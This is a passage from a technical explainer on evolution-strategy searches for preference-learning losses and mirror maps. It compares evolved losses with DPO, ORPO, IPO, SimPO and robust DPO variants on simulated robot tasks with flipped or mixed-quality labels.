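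| −1.2 | 2615.6 | 2855.6 | 1440 | −31,387 |
| 1.1 | 2847.9 | 2627.9 | 1210 | 31,327 |
| Mean | | | 967 | 4,642 |

The last column uses the unpaired formula, F(ζ + σε) · ε/σ, which also averages to the correct gradient over enough draws. Its individual values are far off because each one includes the whole reward of nearly 3000. Subtracting the two rewards in a pair cancels the part they share, and the mean of three pairs is already close to 1000. With that estimate and a learning rate of 0.0001, plain gradient ascent would move ζ from 0.5 to about 0.6.

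In this example, each pair gives exactly ε² times the true gradient, and ε² averages to 1. With a less regular F, the estimate also has an error. *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) shows that pairing cancels all the even-order terms and leaves an error of order σ². Salimans and colleagues describe the same effect as blurring F, so that the method climbs the average of F over nearby parameter values. This is probably an advantage in a search over losses, since a loss that works only at one exact setting scores poorly after blurring.

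The formula is the same with many parameters. For small σ, the difference in brackets is about 2σ times the slope of F along ε, so each pair measures the slope in one random direction, and averaging over directions recovers the whole gradient. The method only loosely resembles biological evolution. The altered copies form a population and each round is a generation, but the search discards every copy after each round and keeps only ζ.

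### One generation, step by step

1. The program draws 128 random perturbations and applies each in both directions, which gives 256 candidate losses.
2. It trains 256 agents, one with each loss, on the same kind of preference data. Each agent makes 12 passes over the pairs, two pairs at a time, with a learning rate of 0.001. The program scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds 1.3, so a very steep candidate loss can't wreck a policy in one update.
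3. Each trained agent then attempts the task 100 times in the simulator. These attempts are called rollouts, and the average true reward over them is the agent's score F̂.
4. The program combines the 256 scores into one gradient estimate and passes it to Adam, a standard optimiser, which updates ζ with a learning rate of 0.02.

Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so the steps stay moderate even though the rewards are in the thousands. The perturbation size σ starts at 0.03 and decays by a factor of 0.999 per generation, reaching about 0.023 after 256 generations.

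Alfano and colleagues ran 256 generations on the Three-Legged Ant (TLA), where a trained walker has to stop using one leg, and 128 on Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns from scratch. The totals below follow from their settings:

| | TLA | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained per generation | 256 | 256 |
| Generations | 256 | 128 |
| Agents trained per search | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| Preference pairs in the dataset | 1,280 | 5,120 |
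| Updates per agent | 7,680 | 30,720 |
| Policy updates per search | about 500 million | about 1 billion |
| Scored rollouts per search | 6.6 million | 3.3 million |

Each search produces one loss for one kind of dataset. The paper reports nine evolved losses for TLA. Each search trained 65,536 agents, so the nine took almost 590,000 training runs, not counting the tuning of the hand-made losses. All of this ran on four NVIDIA L40S graphics processors (GPUs).

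Software built on JAX makes this possible. JAX is a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs and can turn a program written for one agent into one that runs hundreds in parallel. Alfano and colleagues combined it with brax, a physics simulator written in JAX, and evosax, a JAX library of evolution strategies. With brax, both the policy and the simulated robot stay on the GPU, whereas a more conventional simulator runs on ordinary processors and exchanges data with the GPU at every step. The policies are also tiny compared with a language model.

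The 256 training runs in a generation don't depend on each other, so the program can divide them among processors and collect only one score from each run. Salimans and colleagues used this to spread their searches over 1,440 processors. As a rough guide to running time, a search by Alfano, Towers and colleagues with a network of the same width took about 12 hours on four A40 GPUs, though on much simpler grid worlds. If one training run took an hour, as fine-tuning a language model easily can, 65,536 runs in sequence would take seven and a half years. A search run directly on language models therefore has to use a far smaller population.

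### Why not differentiate through the training run?

Training is a sequence of calculations, so in principle the chain rule could give the exact effect of ζ on the final policy. Let θ_k be the policy's parameters after update k. A change in the loss alters every update, and the effect of the change at update k on the final policy passes through all the later ones:

∂θ_T/∂θ_k = (∂θ_T/∂θ_{T−1}) · … · (∂θ_{k+1}/∂θ_k).

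On TLA, T is 7,680. If each factor enlarged a small change by 1%, the product would enlarge it about 10³³ times, and if each factor shrank it by 1%, almost nothing would be left. Computing the product would also require storing or recomputing the intermediate states of the whole run.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, measured this instability in two problems similar to the loss search. They differentiated through the brax simulation of Ant, the robot on which TLA is based, and the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. They also differentiated through the training of a small image classifier to improve a learned optimiser, which is a network that computes the training updates. The variance grew modestly for some settings of the optimiser and exploded for others. In both experiments, the reward or loss became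 smooth once they averaged it over random variation. That explains how a method that uses only scores can estimate the gradient more accurately than exact differentiation.

A common workaround, truncation, differentiates through only a short stretch of training at a time. This saves memory and limits the explosion, but it biases the result because it ignores the later effects of a change. A loss that speeds up the first few hundred updates but ruins the policy afterwards would look good. Alfano and colleagues give this bias and the memory limits as their reasons for using evolution strategies. Their search avoids truncation by training every agent to the end.

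However, ζ changes only once for every 256 complete training runs. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) describes a method that updates parameters like ζ after each short stretch of training and carries correction terms forward to remove the truncation bias. This method could suit a loss search in which a complete training run takes a lot of compute, but it would need a useful score partway through training.

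Evolution strategies also give noisy gradient estimates. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) lists high variance, a need for many samples and poor scaling with the number of parameters as the weaknesses of the basic method. Three networks with 126 units each have 756 weights in total, not counting offsets, and a generation tests only 128 random directions among them. Even with perfectly accurate scores, the cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one would be about 0.38, where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none. The estimate still points uphill on average, and it takes far fewer training runs than the 1,512 needed to test each weight in both directions. The effective number of parameters is probably well below 756, since many units can do the same job. Salimans and colleagues argue that this number, rather than the raw count, determines the difficulty.

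The scores are noisy too. Averaging over 100 rollouts reduces the effect of chance events in the simulator, but not the effect of luck in training. On clean TLA data, the standard error that Alfano and colleagues report for 25 DPO agents implies that individual agents' scores have a standard deviation of about 290 points. If candidate losses produce a similar spread and the two agents in a pair train with different random seeds, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 400 points from chance alone. One pair is therefore weak evidence of which loss is better. Averaging over 128 pairs cuts the noise by a factor of about 11, and Adam smooths it further by combining gradients from successive generations.

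Failed agents can also distort the estimate. An agent on TLA can score thousands of points below zero because the task penalises use of the fourth leg. The formula in the MPO paper uses the raw difference between scores, so a pair with scores of 3,500 and −4,000 counts 75 times as much as a pair whose scores differ by 100. Salimans and colleagues replaced scores with ranks to limit the influence of outliers, and Alfano, Towers and colleagues recorded only which member of each pair did better.

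### The outer loop sees the true reward

The inner learner trains offline, but the search needs online access to the target environment because every F̂ is an average of true rewards from new rollouts there. A TLA dataset contains 2,560 trajectories, and the search on it scores about 6.6 million more, or 2,560 for each trajectory in the dataset.

With that much access to the true reward, one could train a good agent for the same task without preference learning. Alfano and colleagues trained the target agent for TLA, whose trajectories appear in the datasets, directly in the TLA environment. An evolved loss is therefore useful only if it also works on tasks or data where no true reward is available.

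This access to the true reward also complicates comparisons with hand-made losses. Alfano and colleagues tuned the settings of those losses for each dataset and reported the best result, so the hand-made losses benefited from the true reward too. But tuning adjusts only a few numbers in a fixed formula, whereas the search had 65,536 training runs to reshape the formula itself. When an evolved loss does well on the kind of dataset it evolved on, part of its advantage may come from a closer fit to that kind of dataset, so results on other datasets are a fairer test.

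Real preference data has no equivalent of F̂. It contains human labels, some of them wrong, but no function that returns the true quality of a new response. A company could set aside some pairs and check how often each trained policy agrees with their labels. If the label errors are random, the better policy would still score higher. For example, with 30% of the labels wrong, a policy that ranks 90% of pairs correctly agrees with 66% of the labels, and one that ranks 80% correctly agrees with 62%. However, users only care about how well a policy writes responses, which is a different skill from ranking existing ones.

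If another model supplied the scores, the search would also exploit that model's mistakes, such as a preference for long answers. In the robot experiments, Alfano and colleagues set the proportion of flipped labels and evolved losses for particular proportions. Someone with real data would have to estimate the proportion in their data before choosing one of those losses.

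## Had learned mirror maps worked in reinforcement learning before?

Three of the five people who developed MPO had already used evolution strategies to search for mirror maps in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy collects its own data and receives the reward. The evolved maps beat the standard one on every task they were evolved on, and usually on other tasks too.

### Policy mirror descent

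The algorithm in that earlier work is policy mirror descent (PMD). Each update starts from an estimate of Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. Averaged over the states that the current policy π_t visits, the new policy maximises

η · Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s, a) − D_h(π, π_t).

The first term is the expected value of the new policy's actions, the second is the Bregman divergence from the current policy, and η sets the balance between them. *Convex Optimization* (2014) describes mirror descent in general the same way, with each step improving a linear approximation of the objective without moving too far from the previous point. The objective behind MPO also has this form, but its reference policy stays fixed, while PMD uses the current policy as the reference for each update.

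The usual mirror map is the negative entropy, which turns PMD into an algorithm called natural policy gradient. It multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ) and rescales. The squared norm (here with φ(x) = x) adds ηQ to each probability instead, shifts them all by the same amount so that they sum to one, and cuts off any that would be negative. Suppose that three actions have Q-values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the policy starts out uniform, and η = 1:

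| | Best action | Middle action | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy, one update | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Negative entropy, two updates | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Squared norm, one update | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Squared norm, two updates | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the squared norm, the policy settles much faster on the action with the highest Q-value, which helps if the Q-values are right. If they are wrong, the policy stops trying other actions and so collects no data that could correct them.

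### What convergence theory predicts

Alfano, Towers and colleagues wanted to know whether the choice of map makes a practical difference. They adapted two results that Xiao proved in 2022. In the first, the average value of the policies over T updates falls short of the best possible value by at most

(1/T) · [D₀/(η(1 − γ)) + 1/(1 − γ)²] + 4E/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, D₀ is the average divergence between the optimal policy and the starting policy, and E is the largest error in any estimated Q-value. The mirror map appears explicitly only in D₀, and setting η = D₀(1 − γ) removes D₀ from the bound. The map can still affect E indirectly, by changing which policies the algorithm passes through. Taken at face value, the bound suggests that the map hardly matters.

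However, the bound is too loose to settle the question. In their first experiment, Alfano, Towers and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and T = 128. At these values, the bound would be 78 even if D₀ contributed nothing, and an estimation error of 0.001 would add another 40. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, and the bound allows almost any difference between maps.

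The second result is that a single update can lower the value by at most E times the largest change in the policy, divided by 1 − γ. Maps that produce small policy changes should therefore cause fewer setbacks.

The choice of map can also affect whether the policy converges. *Does Policy Mirror Descent Converge in Policy with Non-Decomposable Mirror Maps?* (2026) constructs a problem with one state and three actions in which PMD reaches the optimal value but the policy never settles. The third action's probability goes to zero, while the first action's keeps drifting between about 0.38 and 0.62. The counterexample does not cover maps built from potentials, because they split into a sum over actions and the map in this example doesn't.

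### Grid worlds

The first experiment used Grid-World, a family of tasks with few enough states to compute the exact Q-values and hence the estimation error. Alfano, Towers and colleagues represented φ⁻¹ with the same kind of network that MPO later used, and made sure the search could find both standard maps. The search ran for 512 generations of 512 candidates each, over randomly drawn tasks.

They then tested the learned map on 256 random tasks and on five fixed layouts from earlier papers. In every case it reached the highest final value, followed by the squared norm and then the negative entropy. The learned map improved more slowly than the other two at first but overtook them later. The paper shows the gains only as curves.

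The estimation errors followed the same order as the values, so the best map had the largest error, whereas the bound would suggest the reverse. One possible reason is that E is the worst error over all states, including those that a good policy rarely visits, so there is little data on them. The second result fit the theory better. Early in training, the learned map made the smallest policy changes and its value dipped less often.

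A smaller step size could produce the same pattern, though. Multiplying a mirror map by a constant has the same effect as dividing η by that constant, so the search could tune the step size along with the map's shape. The two standard maps shared one group of settings, which Alfano, Towers and colleagues chose for their average performance. The paper doesn't compare the maps with each at its own best step size, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the shape.

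### Control problems and small games

For larger problems, Alfano, Towers and colleagues used Approximate Mirror Policy Optimization (AMPO), a neural-network version of PMD introduced in *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023). In AMPO, a network gives each action a score that roughly accumulates the action's Q-values over past updates, and the potential φ converts these scores into probabilities.

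To keep the search small, Alfano, Towers and colleagues represented φ as a chain of straight segments rising from 0 to 1. They evolved it with a different method, sep-CMA-ES, which samples candidates from a normal distribution, moves the distribution's centre towards the best ones and adjusts its spread separately for each parameter. Every search started near the negative entropy. For the games, each generation had 128 candidates, which trained for a million steps each in 500 generations and ten million steps each in another 100. Evolving one map took about 190 billion simulated steps in total.

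The tasks were two classic control problems (Acrobot and CartPole) and three simplified Atari games from the MinAtar suite. Each row below is a map and each column a task. The scores are averages over 100 runs, and higher is better, including for Acrobot, where all scores are negative:

| Map evolved on | Acrobot | CartPole | Asterix | Freeway | SpaceInvaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −88.5 | 476.4 | 24.0 | 56.0 | 144.0 |
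| CartPole | −83.8 | 499.9 | 27.3 | 52.3 | 100.1 |
| Asterix | −103.6 | 490.9 | 30.2 | 58.6 | 122.0 |
| Freeway | −82.5 | 457.5 | 3.2 | 58.2 | 143.9 |
| SpaceInvaders | −78.3 | 489.6 | 4.4 | 22.3 | 170.2 |
| Negative entropy | −105.6 | 359.1 | 17.8 | 53.7 | 81.8 |

Every learned map beat the negative entropy on the task it was evolved for. The gain was 8% on Freeway, 39% on CartPole and 70% on Asterix, and the SpaceInvaders score doubled. Alfano, Towers and colleagues write that the Asterix score more than doubled too, but their table doesn't support this. The comparisons somewhat favour the learned maps, because the other settings were tuned for the negative entropy's average performance across a whole suite of tasks, while each map was evolved for a single task.

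The results on other tasks avoid most of this problem, since a map learned on one task had no chance to adapt to another. The map beat the negative entropy in 16 of these 20 cases. Of the four failures, one was slight and three were severe. The Freeway and SpaceInvaders maps scored about 80% below the negative entropy on Asterix, and the SpaceInvaders map scored less than half as much as the negative entropy on Freeway. A map's performance on its own task did not predict these failures, since the SpaceInvaders map had the largest relative gain on its own game.

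The map evolved on a task was also not always the best one for it. On Acrobot, three of the four maps evolved on other tasks did better than Acrobot's own map, and the squared norm tied with it. On CartPole, all five learned maps beat the negative entropy by about 100 points or more. The negative entropy may simply have been a poor choice for these two control problems, one that many other maps would improve on.

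The learned maps all gave the worst actions zero probability once the scores differed by a fairly small amount, whereas the negative entropy never gives any action zero probability. Alfano, Towers and colleagues suggest that this avoids wasting samples on bad actions. They also warn that it could stop a policy from exploring enough in harder tasks, where early estimates are noisier.

The final experiment, which used simulated robots in brax, is the closest to the later preference work. The map was evolved on Hopper alone, over 256 generations, but it also outperformed the negative entropy on the other two robots, Halfcheetah and Ant, whose bodies are quite different. The evidence is more limited here, with eight runs per robot and results shown only as curves.

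### Earlier searches for update rules

The idea of evolving part of a reinforcement-learning algorithm while keeping its guarantees goes back to *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022). Its algorithm, abbreviated DPO, is unrelated to Direct Preference Optimization, which appeared a year later.

Their search space came from *Mirror Learning* (2022), a framework in which each update maximises the expected advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average) minus a penalty called the drift. The drift must never be negative, and both it and its gradient must be zero when the policy doesn't change. In theory, any such drift guarantees that the policy never gets worse and converges to the best return. Bregman divergences qualify, but the class is wider because a drift need not be convex. PPO also fits, because its rule of ignoring further changes once a probability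 has moved far enough can be written as a drift. Alfano, Towers and colleagues preferred PMD because it also has guarantees for a finite number of updates and for imperfect value estimates.

Lu, Kuba and colleagues represented the drift with a small network that took the advantage A and the ratio r between an action's new and old probabilities. They started the search from PPO's drift and ran it on Ant alone. The result beat PPO on most of the other brax tasks without retuning. A search from scratch, run on 350 specialised processors for two days, did much worse than the one that started from PPO.

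They then examined the evolved network and wrote a formula that reproduced its main features:

- for A ≥ 0, the drift is the positive part of (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A/2);
- for A < 0, it is the positive part of A log r − 0.6 tanh(A log r/0.6).

For an action with A = −1, this formula lowers the action's probability to about 56% of its old value and raises it again if it falls further, so the policy keeps trying actions that have looked bad. When the advantage is positive, the push towards the action fades gradually as r grows. The formula matched the network's performance, so the search produced a rule that people could read and reuse. Lu, Kuba and colleagues caution that such a rule may still depend on details of the PPO code in which it evolved.

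In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the drift network the fraction of training completed as an extra input. They evolved it on MinAtar's SpaceInvaders, and it outperformed both PPO and the version without the extra input across a wide range of MinAtar and brax tasks, with three runs each. It often passed PPO only near the end of training. The evolved rule encouraged varied behaviour and freely made promising actions more likely early in training, and did the opposite by the end.

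The same paper supports the choice of evolution strategies. Jackson and colleagues trained a second kind of learned objective both by differentiating through a short window of updates and by evolving it over the whole training run. Only the evolved version adapted to the length of training, and agents trained with it earned more reward at every length tested.

### From rewards to preference pairs

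These results gave Alfano and colleagues good reason to try the same search on preference losses. A learned alternative had outperformed the logarithm in every setting where they had tried one, and most of the learned maps had also worked on tasks other than the one they were learned on. The outer loop of the MPO search also works as before, since it scores each trained policy on the true reward.

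The analogy is weaker in the inner loop. In reinforcement learning, the mirror map affects which data the policy collects, and the proposed explanations for the gains depend on this. A map can save samples by dropping bad actions, and a drift can help by sustaining exploration. A policy that learns from a fixed set of pairs doesn't collect samples or explore, so a better map would have to help in some other way, such as by changing how strongly each pair affects the policy.

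Mistakes also persist longer when a policy is trained on a fixed preference dataset. If PMD overrates an action, the policy takes it more often, and the lower-than-expected reward can correct the estimate. A flipped preference label stays in the dataset and pushes the policy in the wrong direction on every pass. None of the earlier experiments trained policies on false rewards or labels, so they didn't test whether a learned map would work with noisy data.

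Alfano and colleagues also could not reuse the learned maps. Those maps convert scores for a handful of actions, while a preference loss deals with the far more extreme probabilities of whole trajectories. The only property that all the learned maps for control problems and games shared was that they gave the worst actions zero probability, and the MPO theorem has to exclude that property.

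## How do the discovered losses compare with DPO and ORPO on noisy and mixed-quality data?

On clean data, the best evolved losses slightly outperform the best hand-made ones. The gap becomes large when the data contain many flipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped, one evolved loss brings the robot most of the way to its target, while DPO leaves it performing worse than before training. It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from the search, because the hand-made losses were sensitive to tuning and none was designed for flipped labels.

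### Two robot tasks and three kinds of data

On TLA, the main task, Alfano and colleagues start preference training from an agent that scores about 6,000 for walking forward on all four legs. Under TLA's penalties, this agent scores only 1,700, while the target agent scores 3,900. Training should move the first agent towards the target agent's score. The task is meant to resemble fine-tuning a language model, which has to keep its general skills while adopting a new constraint.

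In the base set, every pair compares a trajectory from the target agent with one from the original agent. The noisy sets use these pairs but flip some of the labels. In the mixed-quality set, each trajectory is drawn at random from either agent.

A simulated Bradley-Terry judge labels the pairs from the true rewards. In the first version of the paper, from November 2024, the standard judge picked the better of two trajectories with rewards of 2,100 and 1,800 95% of the time. The same judge would mislabel a pair with rewards of 2,100 and 900 less than once in 100,000 comparisons, so the base sets have practically no wrong labels.

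On Hopper, the policy learns from scratch using pairs from an expert agent that scores 2,100 and a poor one that scores 900.

Alfano and colleagues trained 25 agents for each combination of loss and dataset. In the later version of the paper, they tuned the hand-made losses separately for each dataset but kept the settings of each evolved loss fixed, which puts the evolved losses at a disadvantage on datasets other than the ones they were evolved on.

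### Scores on the Three-Legged Ant

The table gives the mean true reward and its standard error. The last three rows show evolved losses for which the search could also change the outer function g.

| Loss | Base | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 3287 ± 62 | 2733 ± 45 | 2345 ± 37 | 2049 ± 33 |
| DPO | 3528 ± 58 | 3082 ± 80 | 2530 ± 97 | 1519 ± 140 |
| ORPO | 3087 ± 322 | 2841 ± 50 | 2359 ± 43 | 1953 ± 37 |
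| CPO | 3450 ± 55 | 2967 ± 58 | 2427 ± 44 | 2000 ± 35 |
| IPO | 3618 ± 44 | 3162 ± 66 | 2392 ± 136 | 1133 ± 115 |
| SimPO | 3683 ± 78 | 2314 ± 752 | 118 ± 715 | −3828 ± 341 |
| One-step MPO, evolved at ε = 0.3 | 3931 ± 69 | 3834 ± 82 | 3735 ± 84 | 3417 ± 82 |
| One-step MPO, evolved on mixed-quality data | 3560 ± 333 | 3371 ± 410 | 3230 ± 259 | 2681 ± 251 |
| Two-step MPO, evolved on mixed-quality data | 3736 ± 51 | 3488 ± 73 | 2992 ± 87 | 2253 ± 125 |

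Imitation alone accounts for most of the improvement on clean data. SFT closes 72% of the gap between the original agent's score of 1,700 and the target agent's 3,900, while DPO closes 83% and the loss evolved at ε = 0.3 closes all of it.

DPO scores higher than ORPO on the base set and at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, but only the lead at ε = 0.1 is more than two standard errors. ORPO's base score is especially uncertain, with a standard error of 322 over 25 agents. A single failed agent that scored about 8,000 points below the others could produce an error that large. The other 24 would then average about 3,400, close to DPO's score. At ε = 0.3, ORPO leads by 434 points.

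ORPO also stays within two standard errors of plain SFT in every column. Its preference term therefore adds little on this task, which may be why it scores higher than DPO on the noisiest data. At ε = 0.3, DPO scores 1,519, below the 1,700 that the original agent earned with no training, and IPO and SLiC-HF drop to about 1,130. SimPO has neither an SFT term nor a reference policy to constrain it. It has the best base score of the hand-made losses but by far the worst score at ε = 0.3.

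Two other baselines give reason to question the comparison. One is KTO, which learns from single outputs marked as good or bad. It scores between 1,442 and 1,551 in all four columns, so training with it makes the original agent slightly worse even on clean data.

The other is R-DPO, which corrects DPO for length by adding a term proportional to the difference in length between the two outputs. When both have 1,000 steps, the term is zero and the loss is identical to DPO's. Yet R-DPO scores 2,606 on the base set, 922 points less than DPO. Unless some trajectories ended early and counted as shorter, the gap must come from the settings or the code. Differences of several hundred points in this benchmark may therefore have little to do with the loss formulas.

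### Performance away from the home dataset

The loss evolved at ε = 0.3 has the highest score in every column, including those for data it was not evolved on. It beats the best hand-designed loss in Alfano and colleagues' comparison by 248 points on the base set, 642 at ε = 0.1 and 1,205 at ε = 0.2. These results can't be explained by the loss fitting one noise level closely.

Other evolved losses generalise less well. A one-step loss evolved at ε = 0.1 with a free outer function g reaches 3,724 on its own setting but only 1,771 at ε = 0.3, less than SFT. Another, evolved at the same noise level with g fixed to the log-sigmoid, reaches 3,813 on its own setting and still scores 3,279 at ε = 0.3. The worst is a one-step loss evolved on mixed-quality data, also with a fixed g, which scores 3,206 on the base set and −3,967 at ε = 0.3. Four of the nine evolved losses score below SFT at ε = 0.3,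 and a fifth beats it by only 25 points.

Choosing the best of nine after seeing the scores also inflates the winner's score somewhat, but is unlikely to account for 1,000 points. The more important limitation is that all four columns use the same robot and the same two agents, so they show only that the winning loss tolerates different amounts of random label noise on TLA.

On mixed-quality TLA data, DPO again does better than ORPO, and a loss evolved on this kind of data reaches 3,627. The first version of the paper reports a similar result with g fixed, where the evolved loss reaches 3,485 and ORPO reaches 2,425.

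### How mixed-quality data differ from flipped labels

Mixed-quality data resemble noisy data more than they first appear to. In the mixed-quality set, the target agent supplies the chosen trajectory in about 75% of pairs (the half that mix the two agents and the quarter with only its own trajectories) and the rejected one in about 25%. A noisy set with ε = 0.25 has exactly the same shares. The two sets differ in how the trajectories are paired:

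| Chosen and rejected agent | Mixed-quality | Noisy, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Target over original | 50% | 75% |
| Original over target | almost none | 25% |
| Target over target | 25% | none |
| Original over original | 25% | none |

An SFT loss uses only the chosen trajectories, so the pairing doesn't affect it directly. On mixed-quality data, it should therefore score about the same as at ε = 0.25, or roughly 2,200 based on its scores at 0.2 and 0.3. It might do slightly better, since the chosen trajectory is usually the better of two from the same agent. ORPO's score of 2,425 in the first version is fairly close to this estimate, as expected for a loss that behaves much like SFT.

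SFT's score also falls more than the composition of its data would suggest. At ε = 0.3, the chosen trajectories have an average reward of 0.7 × 3,900 + 0.3 × 1,700 = 3,240, only 660 less than on clean data, but the SFT policy's score falls by 1,238. This is probably because the policy can't imitate 70% of the trajectories and leave out the rest. It picks each action from the current state, so it may blend two ways of walking or switch between them within one attempt.

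How outputs are paired can matter a great deal for a preference term. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compare the rate at which an output wins against its opponents in the data with the rate that the current policy implies. They prove that a gradient descent step on the DPO loss makes the output more likely if the first rate is higher and less likely if the second is higher.

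Let z be the difference in implied reward between a target trajectory and an original one. In the noisy set with ε = 0.25, every comparison is between a target trajectory and an original one, and the target trajectory wins 75% of the labels. The policy's implied win rate is σ(z), which reaches 75% at z = 1.1, so DPO stops increasing z there. In the mixed-quality set, a target trajectory also wins 75% of the time on average, because it wins half of its comparisons with other target trajectories and nearly all of those with original ones. But the implied win rate is now the average of 50% and σ(z), which stays below 75% for any finite z, so DPO keeps increasing z. The theorem assumes that each output can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of a robot policy, but it suggests that mixed-quality data should do less damage than flipped labels with the same composition.

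The Hopper results allow a rough check. In the first version, which used the same settings throughout, ORPO scored 975 on the mixed-quality set, 662 at ε = 0.2 and 623 at ε = 0.3. The mixed-quality score is well above the other two scores, although ε = 0.25 lies between those two noise levels.

The difference depends on the curvature of the loss. If the preference term were linear in the margin, its total would depend only on how often each trajectory is chosen and rejected, so the two sets would produce the same average gradient, apart from differences in quality among trajectories by the same agent.

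### Hopper, and a ranking that changed between versions

In the first version of their paper, Alfano and colleagues compared their evolved losses only with ORPO because, they said, it largely outperformed DPO in every setting they had considered. They reported no DPO scores. In the later version, DPO leads on most of the TLA datasets.

ORPO performed about as well in both versions, so DPO must have improved. ORPO's TLA scores went from 3,277 to 3,087 on the base set, well within the error, and from 2,675 to 2,841 at ε = 0.1. Both versions list the same number of passes, batch size, learning rate and gradient limit, but the first used a single group of settings for all robot datasets, tuned for ORPO, while the later one tuned each loss on each dataset. DPO's β is a likely cause, because ORPO has no such setting, so tuning for ORPO couldn't have found a good value for it.

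The earlier claim still holds for Hopper, which supplied 12 of the 15 datasets in the first version's main comparisons:

| Loss on Hopper | Base | Mixed-quality | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, tuned per dataset | 1796 ± 78 | 458 ± 82 | 693 ± 131 |
| ORPO, tuned per dataset | 2022 ± 15 | 1039 ± 20 | 1710 ± 33 |
| CPO, tuned per dataset | 2078 ± 12 | 1078 ± 35 | 1813 ± 33 |
| IPO, tuned per dataset | 2049 ± 13 | 1606 ± 91 | 739 ± 118 |
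| SimPO, tuned per dataset | 2027 ± 15 | 1460 ± 94 | 1794 ± 65 |
| ORPO, first version | 2003 ± 20 | 975 ± 51 | 1519 ± 45 |
| Evolved for each dataset, first version | 2012 ± 11 | 1099 ± 35 | 1724 ± 43 |

With flipped labels, DPO and IPO score below the poor agent's 900, while CPO, SimPO and ORPO stay above 1,700. A policy trained from scratch may need the steady imitation that the SFT term in CPO and ORPO provides, but SimPO does equally well without that term. On the mixed-quality set, IPO scores higher than SimPO, although Alfano and colleagues write that only SimPO clearly beats the poor agent. SimPO needed an unusually high γ of 10 to do well.

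Tuning the baselines removes much of the evolved loss's apparent advantage on Hopper. At ε = 0.1, the evolved loss in the first version led ORPO by 205 points. Tuning ORPO for that dataset reduced the lead to 14 points, and CPO and SimPO both score higher than the evolved loss. On mixed-quality data, tuned IPO beats the evolved loss by about 500 points.

On mixed-quality Hopper data, the search also failed to find the best loss in its own family. A loss that Alfano and colleagues had evolved on mixed-quality TLA data scored 1,735 there, while the loss evolved on the Hopper data itself scored only 1,099. The TLA loss also beat tuned IPO by 129 points, though the combined standard error was about 99 points. A loss that could change during training scored higher still, at 2,032.

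In the first version, flipped labels also did more damage when the two agents differed more. At ε = 0.1, ORPO scored 1,519 when the weaker agent's level was 900 and 1,936 when it was 1,800. With two experts, ORPO did as well as it had on clean data, scoring 2,112, because a flipped label then only swaps one good trajectory for another.

A less reliable judge also did little harm. ORPO still reached 1,858 when the judge mislabelled a quarter of the pairs scoring 2,100 and 1,800. Human annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones, so flipping labels uniformly at random between a good and a bad agent may be a harsher test than real labels. Under such flips, even the evolved losses did poorly on Hopper at high noise levels, scoring 1,127 at ε = 0.2 and 698 at ε = 0.3.

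### Methods built for flipped labels

Alfano and colleagues claim that their discovered losses outperform all known algorithms in the robot settings they targeted, but they don't compare them with the methods designed for wrong labels. Im and Li list four methods that modify DPO for this purpose: conservative DPO, robust DPO, ROPO and Dr. DPO. The similarly named R-DPO is not one of them.

Conservative and robust DPO both assume a known or estimated flip rate ε. Write the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), with z = β(Δ − Δ_ref). Exchanging the labels changes z to −z. Conservative DPO averages the losses under the two possible labels:

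L_conservative = (1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z).

This is a form of label smoothing, which treats each label as only probably right. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second loss instead of adding it:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why, take a pair whose true label gives z. The data contain this label with probability 1 − ε and the opposite one with probability ε. Averaging L_robust over the two cases cancels the ℓ(−z) terms and leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(z)/(1 − 2ε), which equals ℓ(z). The noisy data therefore give the same average loss as clean data would.

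Since ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the formulas simplify to

L_conservative = ℓ(z) + εz and L_robust = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

Conservative DPO thus adds a penalty on large margins, and robust DPO adds a reward for them. The earlier example had nine correct pairs with a margin of 2 and one flipped pair with a margin of −2. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the three losses treat these pairs as follows:

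| Loss, with ε = 0.1 | Weight on a correct pair | Weight on the flipped pair | Net push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.02 | 0.78 | −0.61 |
| Robust DPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | 1.19 |

Ordinary DPO would produce the same net push of 1.19 on ten correctly labelled pairs, so robust DPO has fully corrected for the flipped label. Conservative DPO pushes the margin back down to about 1.5, whereas DPO would settle at 2.2. Conservative DPO can still help when a large model memorises individual pairs, because it stops increasing the margin of a memorised wrong label at 2.2, while DPO would keep increasing it.

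Robust DPO's weight on a pair never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 0.75 at ε = 0.3. The loss therefore keeps pushing on every pair, and training has to stop by some other means. The correction is also right only on average, and the larger weights on both correct and flipped pairs make the gradient noisier.

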